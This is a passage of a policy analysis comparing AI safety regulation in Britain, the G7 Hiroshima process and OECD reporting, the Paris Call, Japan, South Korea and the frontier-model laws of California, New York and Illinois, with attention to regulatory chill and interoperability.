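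Narayan, by then in the cabinet as AI minister, at first played down the need for a bill, saying he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". At Labour's conference he argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass human control. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

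John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed works in Britain risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban. British copyright law also does little about models trained abroad. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Narayan was describing limits on building AI in Britain, but the promised duty concerned models that British people use, nearly all of which come from abroad.

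The government soon sounded more willing to legislate. "We will legislate wherever necessary", Narayan said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October. The government said it would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services. It also wanted to find ways to identify and report near misses. On 19 October, it proposed an amendment.

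Accounts of this clause differ. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it much more broadly. On this reading, the developer of an AI model used by an energy company or data centre could count as a critical supplier, wherever the developer is based. Ministers could then inspect the developer, test its systems, order it to run tests, and impose sanctions if it refused.

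Both descriptions can be accurate, because the clause leaves the details to regulations that ministers will write after consulting industry. Like the original Canadian bill, it creates powers without defining their extent. Until those regulations exist, the clause doesn't specify any test for developers to run.

Smith objects to the clause for two reasons. First, the government added it at the last stage for substantial amendments, probably leaving only one day, 26 October, to scrutinize it. That is a fair complaint about powers this broad. Second, Britain depends on American and Chinese models and can't risk delays in getting them. For example, somebody using OpenAI's tools had just found a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts think runs 70 percent of websites. Defenders without such tools would find flaws later than attackers who had them.

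Smith cites GovAI's figures on late releases in Britain to show that regulation already delays models. But as far as GovAI could tell, those delays were mostly over data protection, so they don't show that a security test would have the same effect.

The clause is evidence against the idea that fear of losing foreign models had stopped Britain from regulating AI at all. In October, without waiting for another country to go first, the government sought a power that, at least on Smith's reading, could apply to any developer whose model runs in a British power station. But the power covers essential services and would not necessarily apply to a chatbot that millions of people use at home.

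### What the Commons committee asked for

On 18 November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in British AI safety rules in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), including the lack of legal powers to obtain models for testing. The committee praised AISI but pointed out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about incidents. It also does not settle what happens when the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees.

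After the government proposed the October clause, the committee made nearly the same complaint that MPs had made in 2024. The table shows how much access to models each arrangement would give the institute.

| Arrangement | Who would have to submit a model? | Is it binding? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' promises of 2023 | The nine companies | No | In use, but without guaranteed access |
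| Labour's planned AI bill | Developers of the most powerful models | Yes | Never introduced |
| October clause | Possibly developers whose models essential services use | Yes, once ministers make regulations | Details left to later regulations |
| Committee's proposal | Frontier developers | Yes | A recommendation |

The committee acknowledged that most leading developers are based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. This makes some of the ten gaps much harder to close than others. Parliament could make the sale of a model conditional on testing, evidence of safety and incident reports, and order a company to stop offering the model in Britain. It could do much less about two other gaps: the internal use of unreleased models and the publication of a model's weights (the files that let anyone run a copy).

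MPs on the committee saw regulation as compatible with growth. They argued that people won't adopt AI they don't trust, and that Britain could export its expertise in checking AI systems. Their argument resembles Smuha's, that good rules can attract customers, and is more convincing for a country that sells testing services than for one that only buys models.

### Seeking international agreement first

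The government preferred to work with other countries first. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027. Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, told Labour's 2026 conference that he would use it to put AI "centre stage" and that a "new global code" would follow. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also wants to use the presidency, and has asked for evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety.

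A code is usually voluntary guidance, whereas a convention is a treaty that binds the countries that ratify it. The committee and the government also disagree about what should come first. The committee lists international cooperation as one of five approaches, alongside targeted laws, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights and criminal penalties for misuse. It warns that each has limitations on its own, and it asks for domestic measures in the short and medium term.

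The G20 suits this purpose because both the United States and China belong to it. A common testing duty there would cover nearly every frontier developer, and a company could not escape it by skipping one medium-sized market. But the G20 decides by consensus, so although Britain can put testing on the agenda as chair, the least willing member can weaken any text. Even if Britain succeeds, the code may not be ready until the end of 2027 or later, and Parliament might then need another year or more to turn it into law. By then, companies would have had more than four years since Labour's election to release models without a general British testing duty.

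Waiting for the G20 also weakens Britain's position within it. If Japan asked what Britain's own law requires, British negotiators would have no AI law to cite.

### Jonathan Reynolds and the fear of losing access

In a BBC interview on 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave the clearest argument against a national law. According to Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, he said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty and that no country could pass such a law on its own. He said the difficulty would come if Britain legislated and "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reports that Reynolds also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear.

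The first of several claims in these statements is that a British law can't slow down the development of frontier AI. That is largely true, since the laboratories are elsewhere and Reynolds described much of the race as being between the United States and China. It is a good answer to Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic who, on the same programme, called for a pause in AI training. But a testing duty aims only to find out whether a model is dangerous before people in Britain use it.

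Reynolds also said that proposing rules with nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the players and no rules. That would be right if the duty covered only developers based in Britain, because Britain has hardly any frontier developers. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Byrne is right on this point, because a rule on sales would apply to every developer with British customers.

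The claim about access is the most serious, but it justifies having no law only if a developer is likely enough to leave. Suppose that losing a leading model for six months would cost Britain £2 billion, and that a legal duty would prevent £100 million more harm than voluntary testing does. The duty is worth having if the chance of losing the model is below 5 percent, because 5 percent of £2 billion is £100 million. The expected loss is £20 million if the chance is 1 percent, but Reynolds would be right if it is 20 percent, because the expected loss would be £400 million.

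A simple testing duty would probably carry little risk of developers delaying or withholding models from Britain. Several leading developers already submit models for testing voluntarily, so the duty would add little work for them. The EU puts heavier duties on the same companies, and GovAI found that they released most of their models there on time. However, GovAI's data end in May 2026, before the EU could fine developers for breaking those duties. Britain is also a smaller market than the EU. The risk would be greater if the law let the institute block a release or delay it for months.

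Companies do sometimes withdraw features from Britain. In early 2025 the government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted customer data. Computing reports that Apple removed its strongest encryption for British users rather than weaken it worldwide. But that order would have weakened a feature Apple was selling, whereas a safety test doesn't require a developer to make its product worse.

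The Guardian reported, and Constantin repeats, that officials feared a new regulator could end AISI's early access to American AI tools. This is more plausible than losing the models altogether, because a company may be frank with scientists who only advise but much more guarded if their findings could lead to a fine. Early access is also valuable because it lets cyber defenders learn what new tools can do before attackers have them. The institute found, for example, that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours.

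The worry applies mainly to what companies share beyond their legal obligations, because a testing duty would guarantee some access. Parliament could reduce the worry by keeping the institute's scientists separate from whichever authority imposes fines. The voluntary arrangement also has gaps, since the institute reportedly did not get access to Mythos 5.1.

British access to AI models may depend as much on the US government as on the companies. The Cabinet Office said that AISI's latest evaluations followed work with leading developers and with the US government. In June 2026 the American order on Fable cut off British users, although Britain had no general AI law. Good relations with the White House might therefore do more for British access than light rules. This makes Reynolds's caution easier to understand, but it also means that dropping the testing duty would not guarantee access.

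### Regulatory chill or a sound reading of Britain's position?

Britain is a fairly convincing case of regulatory chill. The government announced a duty, held it back, and eventually gave the possible loss of foreign products as a reason. The evidence for that reason is weak for 2025, because it comes from anonymous sources and there were good domestic explanations for the delay, but strong for December 2026, when a cabinet minister stated it on television. It is uncertain whether Labour would have passed the duty without this fear, since the copyright dispute alone might have delayed it for most of that time.

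A reasonable fear can deter a government from regulating. Reynolds's caution is sound for a law that tries to stop or slow frontier development, and fairly sound for one that lets a British regulator delay a release indefinitely. It is a much weaker reason to reject a law requiring developers to hand over their models, because most leading developers have already promised to do so. Only days earlier, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become the norm.

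The fear of losing access did more to stop the law than the wish for common rules did. If the British government had mainly wanted interoperability, it could have copied the EU's evaluation duty for the most capable models, which the same companies already have to meet. Its reluctance to do even this suggests that it was more worried about how American companies and the American government would react than about duplicate paperwork.

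The G20 plan combines the two motives, because a common duty would also remove the danger of being the only strict country. Parliament could pass the testing duty now, before the G20 finishes, and have it take effect once a set number of other large markets adopt a similar one. No developer could then single Britain out, and British negotiators would arrive in 2027 with a law that other countries could copy.

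## The Hiroshima AI Process and Japan's AI law

The voluntary code that Meta wanted Canada to match came from the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies. Japan, as the group's chair, started the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, and the code was ready by October. Japan later passed an AI law that requires almost nothing of developers, and the law's official outline refers to international norms. If a weak common text leads countries to adopt weaker rules, Japan is a likely place to find the effect.

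### How the G7 wrote the code

The G7 leaders launched the process six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and told their ministers to develop an international framework for advanced AI. The ministers produced 11 guiding principles and a code of conduct that explains how to carry them out. On 30 October 2023 the leaders welcomed both documents and said they would keep them under review (G7, 2023). In December the G7's digital ministers endorsed a wider package. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, describe it as the first of its kind that the G7's leaders had agreed on.

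The G7 could work quickly partly because the code was voluntary and partly because it could build on earlier commitments. Several American developers had made safety pledges at the White House that July. One of them, Inflection AI, supported the code because it extended such commitments beyond the United States (Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*). The code added little to what these companies had already promised, but it set similar expectations for foreign competitors that had made no such promises.

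The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* calls on developers to take 11 actions:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, using both internal and independent external tests.
2. Look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release.
3. Publish reports on the capabilities, limits and test results of each significant new system.
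4. Share information about risks and incidents with other companies, governments and researchers.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for managing risk.
6. Protect model weights, algorithms and data, including from insiders.
7. Help users identify AI-generated content, for instance through watermarks, where this is technically feasible.
8. Prioritize research on reducing risks.
9. Prioritize systems that address problems such as climate change and global health.
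10. Help to develop international technical standards and, where appropriate, use them.
11. Manage the quality of training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Under the first action, developers should consider whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon or carry out a cyberattack, whether it could copy itself, and whether one failure could set off a chain reaction affecting an entire city. Few governments had legislated on any of these risks in 2023.

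### What the code leaves open

The code applies to "the most advanced AI systems" but gives no threshold for which systems those are, and it sets no level of danger at which a developer has to stop. It tells organizations not to develop or deploy systems that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but each organization judges for itself when a risk is substantial. Suppose two developers find that their models can help a beginner break into a hospital's network. If one holds its model back and the other adds a filter and releases it, both could say that they had followed the code.

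The code has no penalties, and it gives no authority the job of checking compliance. The G7 promised only to propose monitoring tools later.

The EU's AI Act sets binding duties on the same subjects for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice from July 2025 describes how to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties apply either way. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

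| Subject | Hiroshima code | Binding duty in the AI Act | Detail in the EU's code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test internally and externally at several points, particularly before release | Evaluate the model, including through adversarial tests, and reduce systemic risks | Define levels of risk in advance, normally use outside evaluators, and send the AI Office a report by the time of release |
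| Incidents | Share information with public authorities "as appropriate" | Report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay | Make a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Security | Use robust controls suited to the risks, and limit access to model weights | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately | State which kinds of attacker the security is meant to stop, and design it accordingly |

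A developer that meets the EU's duties on these three subjects has already done most of what the Hiroshima code recommends, but following the code may still leave a lot of work to do for the EU. The two texts are closer on how much risk is too much. Both let developers define their own levels of risk, although the EU requires them to write these down beforehand and show them to an authority.

### The reporting framework

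The G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor who applies the code. From July to September 2024, the OECD tested a draft questionnaire on 20 organizations in ten countries. *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), a summary by Italy's G7 presidency, lists the countries as Canada, Denmark, Germany, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. None of the organizations was Italian. They included developers of advanced AI, start-ups, research institutions and firms that specialize in checking other companies' AI.

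After the pilot, the G7 planned to compare the questionnaire with other reporting schemes, so that companies would not have to give the same answers twice. This would not lower any safety standard. The G7 also planned a brand to identify the organizations that take part. Such a brand would reward a company for submitting a report, even if the report described weak safeguards.

The framework opened in February 2025 with structured questions on the 11 actions, including questions about risk assessment and incident reporting. The OECD publishes the answers but doesn't audit the companies. According to Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025), leading AI developers informed the OECD's work on it. That probably made the questions more practical, but it also gave the companies some influence over what they would have to disclose.

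IT Edge News' *OECD launches global framework to monitor application of G7 Hiroshima AI Code* named 13 companies that had pledged to take part. All of them except Amazon are among the 17 organizations whose reports appeared that April, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group. *Reporting Framework*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, puts the number of first responses at 19. By 4 May 2026 the total had reached only 25, although 66 countries and regions had joined the Friends Group, which Japan set up for governments that support the process.

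The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analyzes reports from 20 organizations, though the OECD states on its website that it covers all 25. Many organizations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and AI tools that help staff understand how a model behaves, according to the OECD (2025). Their approaches to identifying and evaluating risks varied as much as the risks that concerned them (OECD's *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management*). This variation is a problem for a scheme meant to make safety practices comparable, because if one company counts successful attacks on its model and another describes its review committee, a reader can't tell which model is safer.

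The OECD described the reports as a sign of a cultural shift towards voluntary transparency. That seems generous, since the reports came from 20 organizations that had volunteered to describe their own practices. But participants also told the OECD that reporting had improved coordination and built expertise inside their organizations, which suggests that it had effects beyond the companies' public image.

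### Whether version 2.0 asks for less

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework on 28 May 2026 and describes it as simpler and more structured, with a particular focus on small and medium-sized firms (OECD, 2026). It has separate questions for companies that develop models and for those that build applications or only use AI. It also covers AI agents, and the OECD presents this as a way to keep up with the technology.

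A firm that only uses a chatbot should therefore have fewer questions to answer, and the public loses little if that firm no longer has to discuss how to secure model weights. The new version doesn't necessarily require less of model developers. In its announcement, the OECD stresses simplicity but doesn't mention removing any subject from the developers' part of the form. But if the new questions are less specific than the old ones, a developer could give a shorter and less informative account of its safety tests.

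The OECD listed 55 organizations that had promised to use the new version. The list included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere, along with the Paris transport operator RATP, the clothing retailer Zalando and a preparatory school. Google and Anthropic were not on it, though both had reported in the first round and may since have decided to update their reports. Meta was on neither this list nor CAIDP's list of the first reports, although it had recommended the Hiroshima process to Canada. Neither list included the American developer xAI or any of the leading Chinese developers.

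Pledges predicted participation fairly well in 2025, so the number of reports could double. That would broaden the scheme but do little for frontier safety if most of the new reports came from companies that don't build frontier models. Keeping reports current may matter more. The OECD invites organizations to update their reports each year but can't require it. Anthropic, for example, published its first report a year before it announced Mythos.

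### Can a voluntary code act as a floor or a ceiling?

The code works a little like a minimum standard for firms that no law covers. The effect is probably strongest in Japan, because seven of the 17 organizations on CAIDP's list are large Japanese technology or telecommunications companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were also on the list, but they had already made similar promises in the United States, so the code mostly gave them a new place to report rather than new things to do. The code does not stop firms from doing less than the minimum, because a firm that ignores it risks only some damage to its reputation.

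The code's wording does not support treating it as a ceiling. It lets governments implement the actions in their own ways, and it calls on developers to follow them "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". The EU, which takes part in the G7, saw no contradiction between the code and stricter rules, and its negotiators agreed on the AI Act about six weeks after the G7 leaders welcomed the code.

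Companies can still argue in political debate that national rules should go no further than the code, as Meta did in Canada. The minister did not withdraw the binding duties in response, so Canada is evidence that companies try to limit national rules this way, but not that they succeed.

Some supporters of the process want it to lead to binding law instead. CAIDP belongs to the Partners' Community, a group of organizations that back the process, but in June 2025 it warned the G7 that voluntary commitments would not provide enough legal clarity to protect human rights. It asked the governments to turn the principles into enforceable law. A country could do this without losing interoperability, for instance by accepting a Hiroshima report as part of the paperwork for a binding duty and asking for whatever it left out.

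### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November 2026, lists the Hiroshima process as one of its foundations. Unlike the Hiroshima code, it has both governments and companies as signatories. The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The declaration was still open to new signatories, which probably explains the extra countries.

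*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the call, while the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did join the discussion.

The declaration goes further than the Hiroshima code on some points. Developers promise to build mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels through which employees can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. These promises matter because an importing country can hardly see what happens inside a foreign laboratory. But the declaration has no deadlines and no common limit on risk. Its wording on verification also varies slightly between versions. The text published by the French president's office, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026),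 lists verification among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian version omits the word.

The Paris Call relies on national law to set its floor. The signers promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognized. In France, Finland and the Netherlands, this can mean the AI Act. Canada, Japan and Britain have no binding standards for testing frontier models, so the promise requires little there until their governments write some.

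Under the same promise, national authorities are expected to set standards, so the Paris Call is harder to use as a ceiling on national rules than the Hiroshima code is. But developers agree to support independent evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", and a company that opposes a testing law could argue that a compulsory test is not an existing practice.

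The planned common framework for evaluating models creates a different risk: it has no completion date, so a government could postpone its own rules for years while waiting for it. Less than a month after the Paris meeting, Britain's business secretary rejected a legal duty to test models before release. The Paris Call did not cause that decision, but evidently it had not committed Britain to legislate.

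The missing deadlines are also relevant to the idea that a common text can be only as strict as its least willing signer allows. Without the United States and China, the remaining governments might have agreed on something stricter. But companies also signed the text, so they could refuse a deadline or risk limit they disliked. A declaration signed only by governments might have been tougher, but fewer developers would then have made public promises.

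### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, most of it took effect on 4 June, and the provisions on a national AI plan and a government headquarters to coordinate it took effect on 1 September.

Article 7 sets out companies' duties. Hogan Lovells' *APAC AI Monitor* (2025) explains that businesses that develop, provide or use AI should try to use it to become more efficient and create new industries, and should cooperate with government measures. The law firm describes these responsibilities as non-binding. Taken literally, neither requires a developer to test a model or report an incident.

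Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion* says that the government will write guidelines in line with international norms, investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights or interests, and give businesses guidance and advice. The Act has no monetary penalties, but it can still influence companies, because a Japanese firm may treat official guidance almost as an order, as the interviewee in Schwab and colleagues' survey said. A foreign developer with few Japanese government contracts has less reason to treat it that way.

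White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law* calls the Act a "fundamental law", which in Japan means one that sets broad policy and leaves the details to other laws. The Act has put very little regulation in place so far, but Article 10 calls on the government to take the legislative and financial steps that AI policy needs, so parliament could later add binding rules for frontier models.

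International cooperation is one of the Act's basic principles. Under Article 3, Japan is to "endeavor to play a leading role" in international cooperation on AI research, development and use, according to the English translation on the government website Japanese Law Translation (2025). The Act doesn't require Japan to match any particular foreign law, and a country could take a leading role with either strict or lenient rules.

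### Did Japan follow its partners or its own preference?

*New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* (Habuka, 2025) describes two publications from the first half of 2024 as strong signals that Japan would introduce new regulation. A team in the governing Liberal Democratic Party had proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to test them and report to the government, with penalties for breaking the rules. The Act of 2025 is clearly weaker than that proposal.

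The change came as Japan's partners were also losing enthusiasm for AI rules. Donald Trump revoked the previous administration's main order on AI in January 2025, and the European Commission had started to promise simpler regulation. On 4 February, a Japanese government study group published the interim report that led to the Act. In the same CSIS article, Habuka concluded that Japan was "hitting the brakes on the race to regulate AI", like the United States and the EU.

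The interim report also mentioned interoperability and, according to a guide from the legal publisher Chambers, stressed alignment with the Hiroshima process and the OECD's AI principles. But it gave another reason for restraint, that the government should respect companies' autonomy and legislate only where their own efforts were likely to fall short. That reason would apply even if no other country had an AI policy.

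The economic motive is better documented. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* describes the law as a direct response to low investment and adoption, and says it deliberately avoids strict rules and penalties that could hold back development. In its summary of the Act, the government cited a ranking that put Japan twelfth in the world for private investment in AI. The government's official outline says Japan should be the "friendliest country to develop and utilize AI". Wanting to attract developers is the usual motive in a race to the bottom, but it is different from wanting to make Japan's rules compatible with other countries' rules.

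Japan already preferred flexible rules before 2025. CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains* links the country's preference for soft law (guidelines and other non-binding texts) to its culture and society. Such cultural explanations are hard to test, and they do not easily explain the binding rules proposed in 2024. Still, they suggest that officials needed little foreign encouragement to choose guidelines.

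Japan had also led the work on the Hiroshima code, so when its officials said that Japanese policy should match the code, they were following a text that already reflected their own approach. Parliament could have matched the code and still made its testing and incident reporting compulsory. A company that followed the code abroad would already have done much of the work. Interoperability probably had more influence on which subjects Japan's guidelines cover than on the decision to leave them without legal force.

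Japan adopted stricter safeguards for personal data in return for an EU adequacy decision. The AI Act offers no such reward to a country that copies it, and a Japanese developer selling in Europe has to comply with the Act whatever Japan's own law requires. Japan therefore had little commercial reason to follow the EU's stricter AI rules.

Most likely, Japan's government wanted a light law for economic reasons and found this easier once its partners began to retreat. If the United States had passed a binding testing law in 2024, Japan might well have kept more of its original plan. Some Japanese policy experts now see an advantage in standing between different systems. CSIS's *Japan’s Agile AI Governance in Action* suggests that Japan could become a "trusted nexus" in a fragmented world. Flexible guidelines make it easier to work with several partners, but they give Japan little to offer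 a partner that wants to rely on Japanese safety checks.

### South Korea's binding law

The Hiroshima code was just as available to South Korea, another American ally with a large technology industry, but South Korea still passed a binding law, the AI Basic Act, in December 2024.

| | Japan's AI Promotion Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Businesses that develop, provide or use AI | Businesses that develop AI or provide services based on it, including some foreign ones |
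| What it requires | Try to use AI productively, and cooperate with the government | Tell users about generative AI, manage the risks of high-impact systems, and assess and reduce the risks of the largest models |
| Is it binding? | Not the duties on businesses | Yes |
| Enforcement | Investigation, guidance and advice | Orders, and fines of up to 30 million won, with no fines for at least the first year |
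| Start | June to September 2025 | January 2026 |

The difference is smaller in practice than on paper. The maximum fine of 30 million won, roughly $20,000, is negligible for a frontier developer, and the government said it would not impose fines during the initial period, to give companies time to adapt. Korea's rules for the largest models also cover fewer models than the EU's because the Korean threshold is higher.

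Korean authorities can still investigate a company and order it to correct a breach, and they can start issuing fines without a new law. Japan's government would need new legislation to do the same. The delay in South Korea therefore weakens enforcement temporarily, while Japan has no binding safety duties on developers to enforce.

South Korea's law passed shortly before Trump returned to office and Japan's passed afterwards, so timing may explain part of the contrast. The two countries' domestic politics also differ, and a comparison of two countries can't separate these causes. But South Korea's law shows that a close American ally could choose binding rules while the Hiroshima code was the main international text on advanced AI. Nothing in the code would prevent Japan from reviving the testing duty proposed in 2024.

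## How American states made their AI laws compatible

American states are a useful comparison for Canada, Britain and Japan because the same few developers sell the same models in every state, and no state can use tariffs to bargain. Three states have passed laws on frontier models. California, which was also the first state to regulate car exhaust, passed its law in September 2025, followed by New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026.

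New York's law is the most informative because its first version shows what lawmakers had agreed on before they had another state's law to match. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's governor signed SB 53, and later rewrote it to match California's law.

### What each law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers choose the danger thresholds and safeguards in their own plans.

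The original version of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), also prohibited developers from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amended version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, does not include this ban.

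Illinois based its law on the other two but added a yearly audit by an independent third party. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The penalties match New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The audit and safety plan requirements take effect a year after the rest of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

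| | California | New York, as passed | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Same as California | Large frontier developers |
| Safety plan | Publish a plan and follow it | Publish a plan, adopt appropriate safeguards, and do not deploy at unreasonable risk | Publish a plan "in detail" and follow it | Publish a plan and follow it, with yearly independent audits |
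| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | January 2026 | 90 days after becoming law | January 2027 | January 2027, with plans and audits from January 2028 |

### Which New York duties fell, rose or stayed

The biggest loss was the ban on deploying dangerous models. New York also cut its maximum penalties by 90 percent, so a company with $500 million in revenue now pays at most $1 million, or 0.2 percent of its revenue, for a first violation. Developers no longer have to keep test records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests. The law also takes effect about nine months later than it would have if Hochul had signed the original version unchanged in December.

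The amendments reduced the obligations of young companies. The original version would have applied in full to a start-up that had spent $200 million on training a frontier model but had only $50 million in revenue. Under the amended law, that start-up has to report incidents and publish basic facts about its model, but it doesn't need a safety plan, and the main penalty clause covers only large developers.

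Other duties became stricter, mostly because New York copied them from California. Large developers must now send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarizing their risk assessments. The threshold for a catastrophe fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to just over 50. The effect on internal use is mixed, however, because the original ban also covered much of a company's own use of its models.

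New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which still runs from when a developer has good reason to believe that one has happened. But the deadline now applies to fewer incidents. The original version would have required a developer to report a theft of model weights that clearly increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The amended law counts a theft of weights as an incident only if it leads to death or injury.

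New York also added provisions that California lacks. One is a new office, funded by the developers, that can issue rules and require further reports, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

The bill introduced in the New York State Senate in March 2025 required yearly independent audits and protected employees who reported dangers. Lawmakers removed both provisions before they passed the bill in June. California's SB 53 was not yet law, so the removal had nothing to do with matching it.

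### Who wanted New York to match California

Hochul asked for the changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That is a fair criticism of the ban on "unreasonable" risk, a term the bill did not define, but it doesn't explain why the penalties had to fall by 90%.

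Industry pressure is probably part of the explanation. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed a clash between technology companies and the bill's sponsors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had also offered SB 53 as a blueprint for other states while no federal framework existed.

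Before Hochul signed the bill, MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, suggested that similar state laws might also be harder for the federal government to override. If so, some supporters of matching laws may have wanted to protect state regulation rather than weaken it.

The legislature resisted part of the change. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Hochul's proposal contained California's 15-day deadline and required a report only once an incident had definitely happened. Lawmakers won back the 72-hour deadline and its earlier starting point after talks that had seemed deadlocked. Hochul might have vetoed the bill if they had refused every change, as Newsom had vetoed a similar California bill in 2024. Matching California's law may therefore have given New Yorkers a weaker law instead of no law.

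SB 53 was a modest model for other states. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, November 2025) contrasted it with New York's original RAISE Act, which would have banned unreasonable risk and given the public recourse against companies that failed to protect them. New York agreed to drop the ban that December.

Illinois moved in the other direction. It had no frontier law to weaken, and it chose New York's 72-hour incident deadline where the two laws it drew on differed. It also added the audits that New York had abandoned. According to Dougherty (2026), its lawmakers wanted a state-led national standard and estimated that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. Developers can hardly give up that much of their home market, so the threat of withholding products is much weaker in these states than in Canada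 or Britain.

The states' laws are compatible but not identical. A developer that reports to New York within 72 hours has also done most of the work for California. The law firm Wiley still objects, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), that the shorter deadline creates "another unique state standard". That is legally true, but sending a second office a report that is already written takes a developer little extra work.

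### Following a federal rule instead of the state's

All three laws also let a developer meet certain state duties by following a federal standard, though no such standard exists yet. This would spare the developer from reporting the same incident under two sets of rules. In California, federal incident-reporting requirements qualify only if they are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, those required by this section". New York's law uses nearly the same words.

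Under this one-way form of equivalence, only a strict federal rule can replace the state's.

In California, the procedure has four steps:

1. The Office of Emergency Services designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that meets the condition.
2. A developer tells the office that it intends to follow the federal standard.
3. The developer then satisfies the state duty for as long as it follows that standard. If it fails to, it breaks state law.
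4. The office must revoke the designation if the federal standard no longer meets the condition.

Under the third step, even voluntary federal guidance can bind a developer that chooses to rely on it. California's attorney general can sue the developer if the federal government does nothing.

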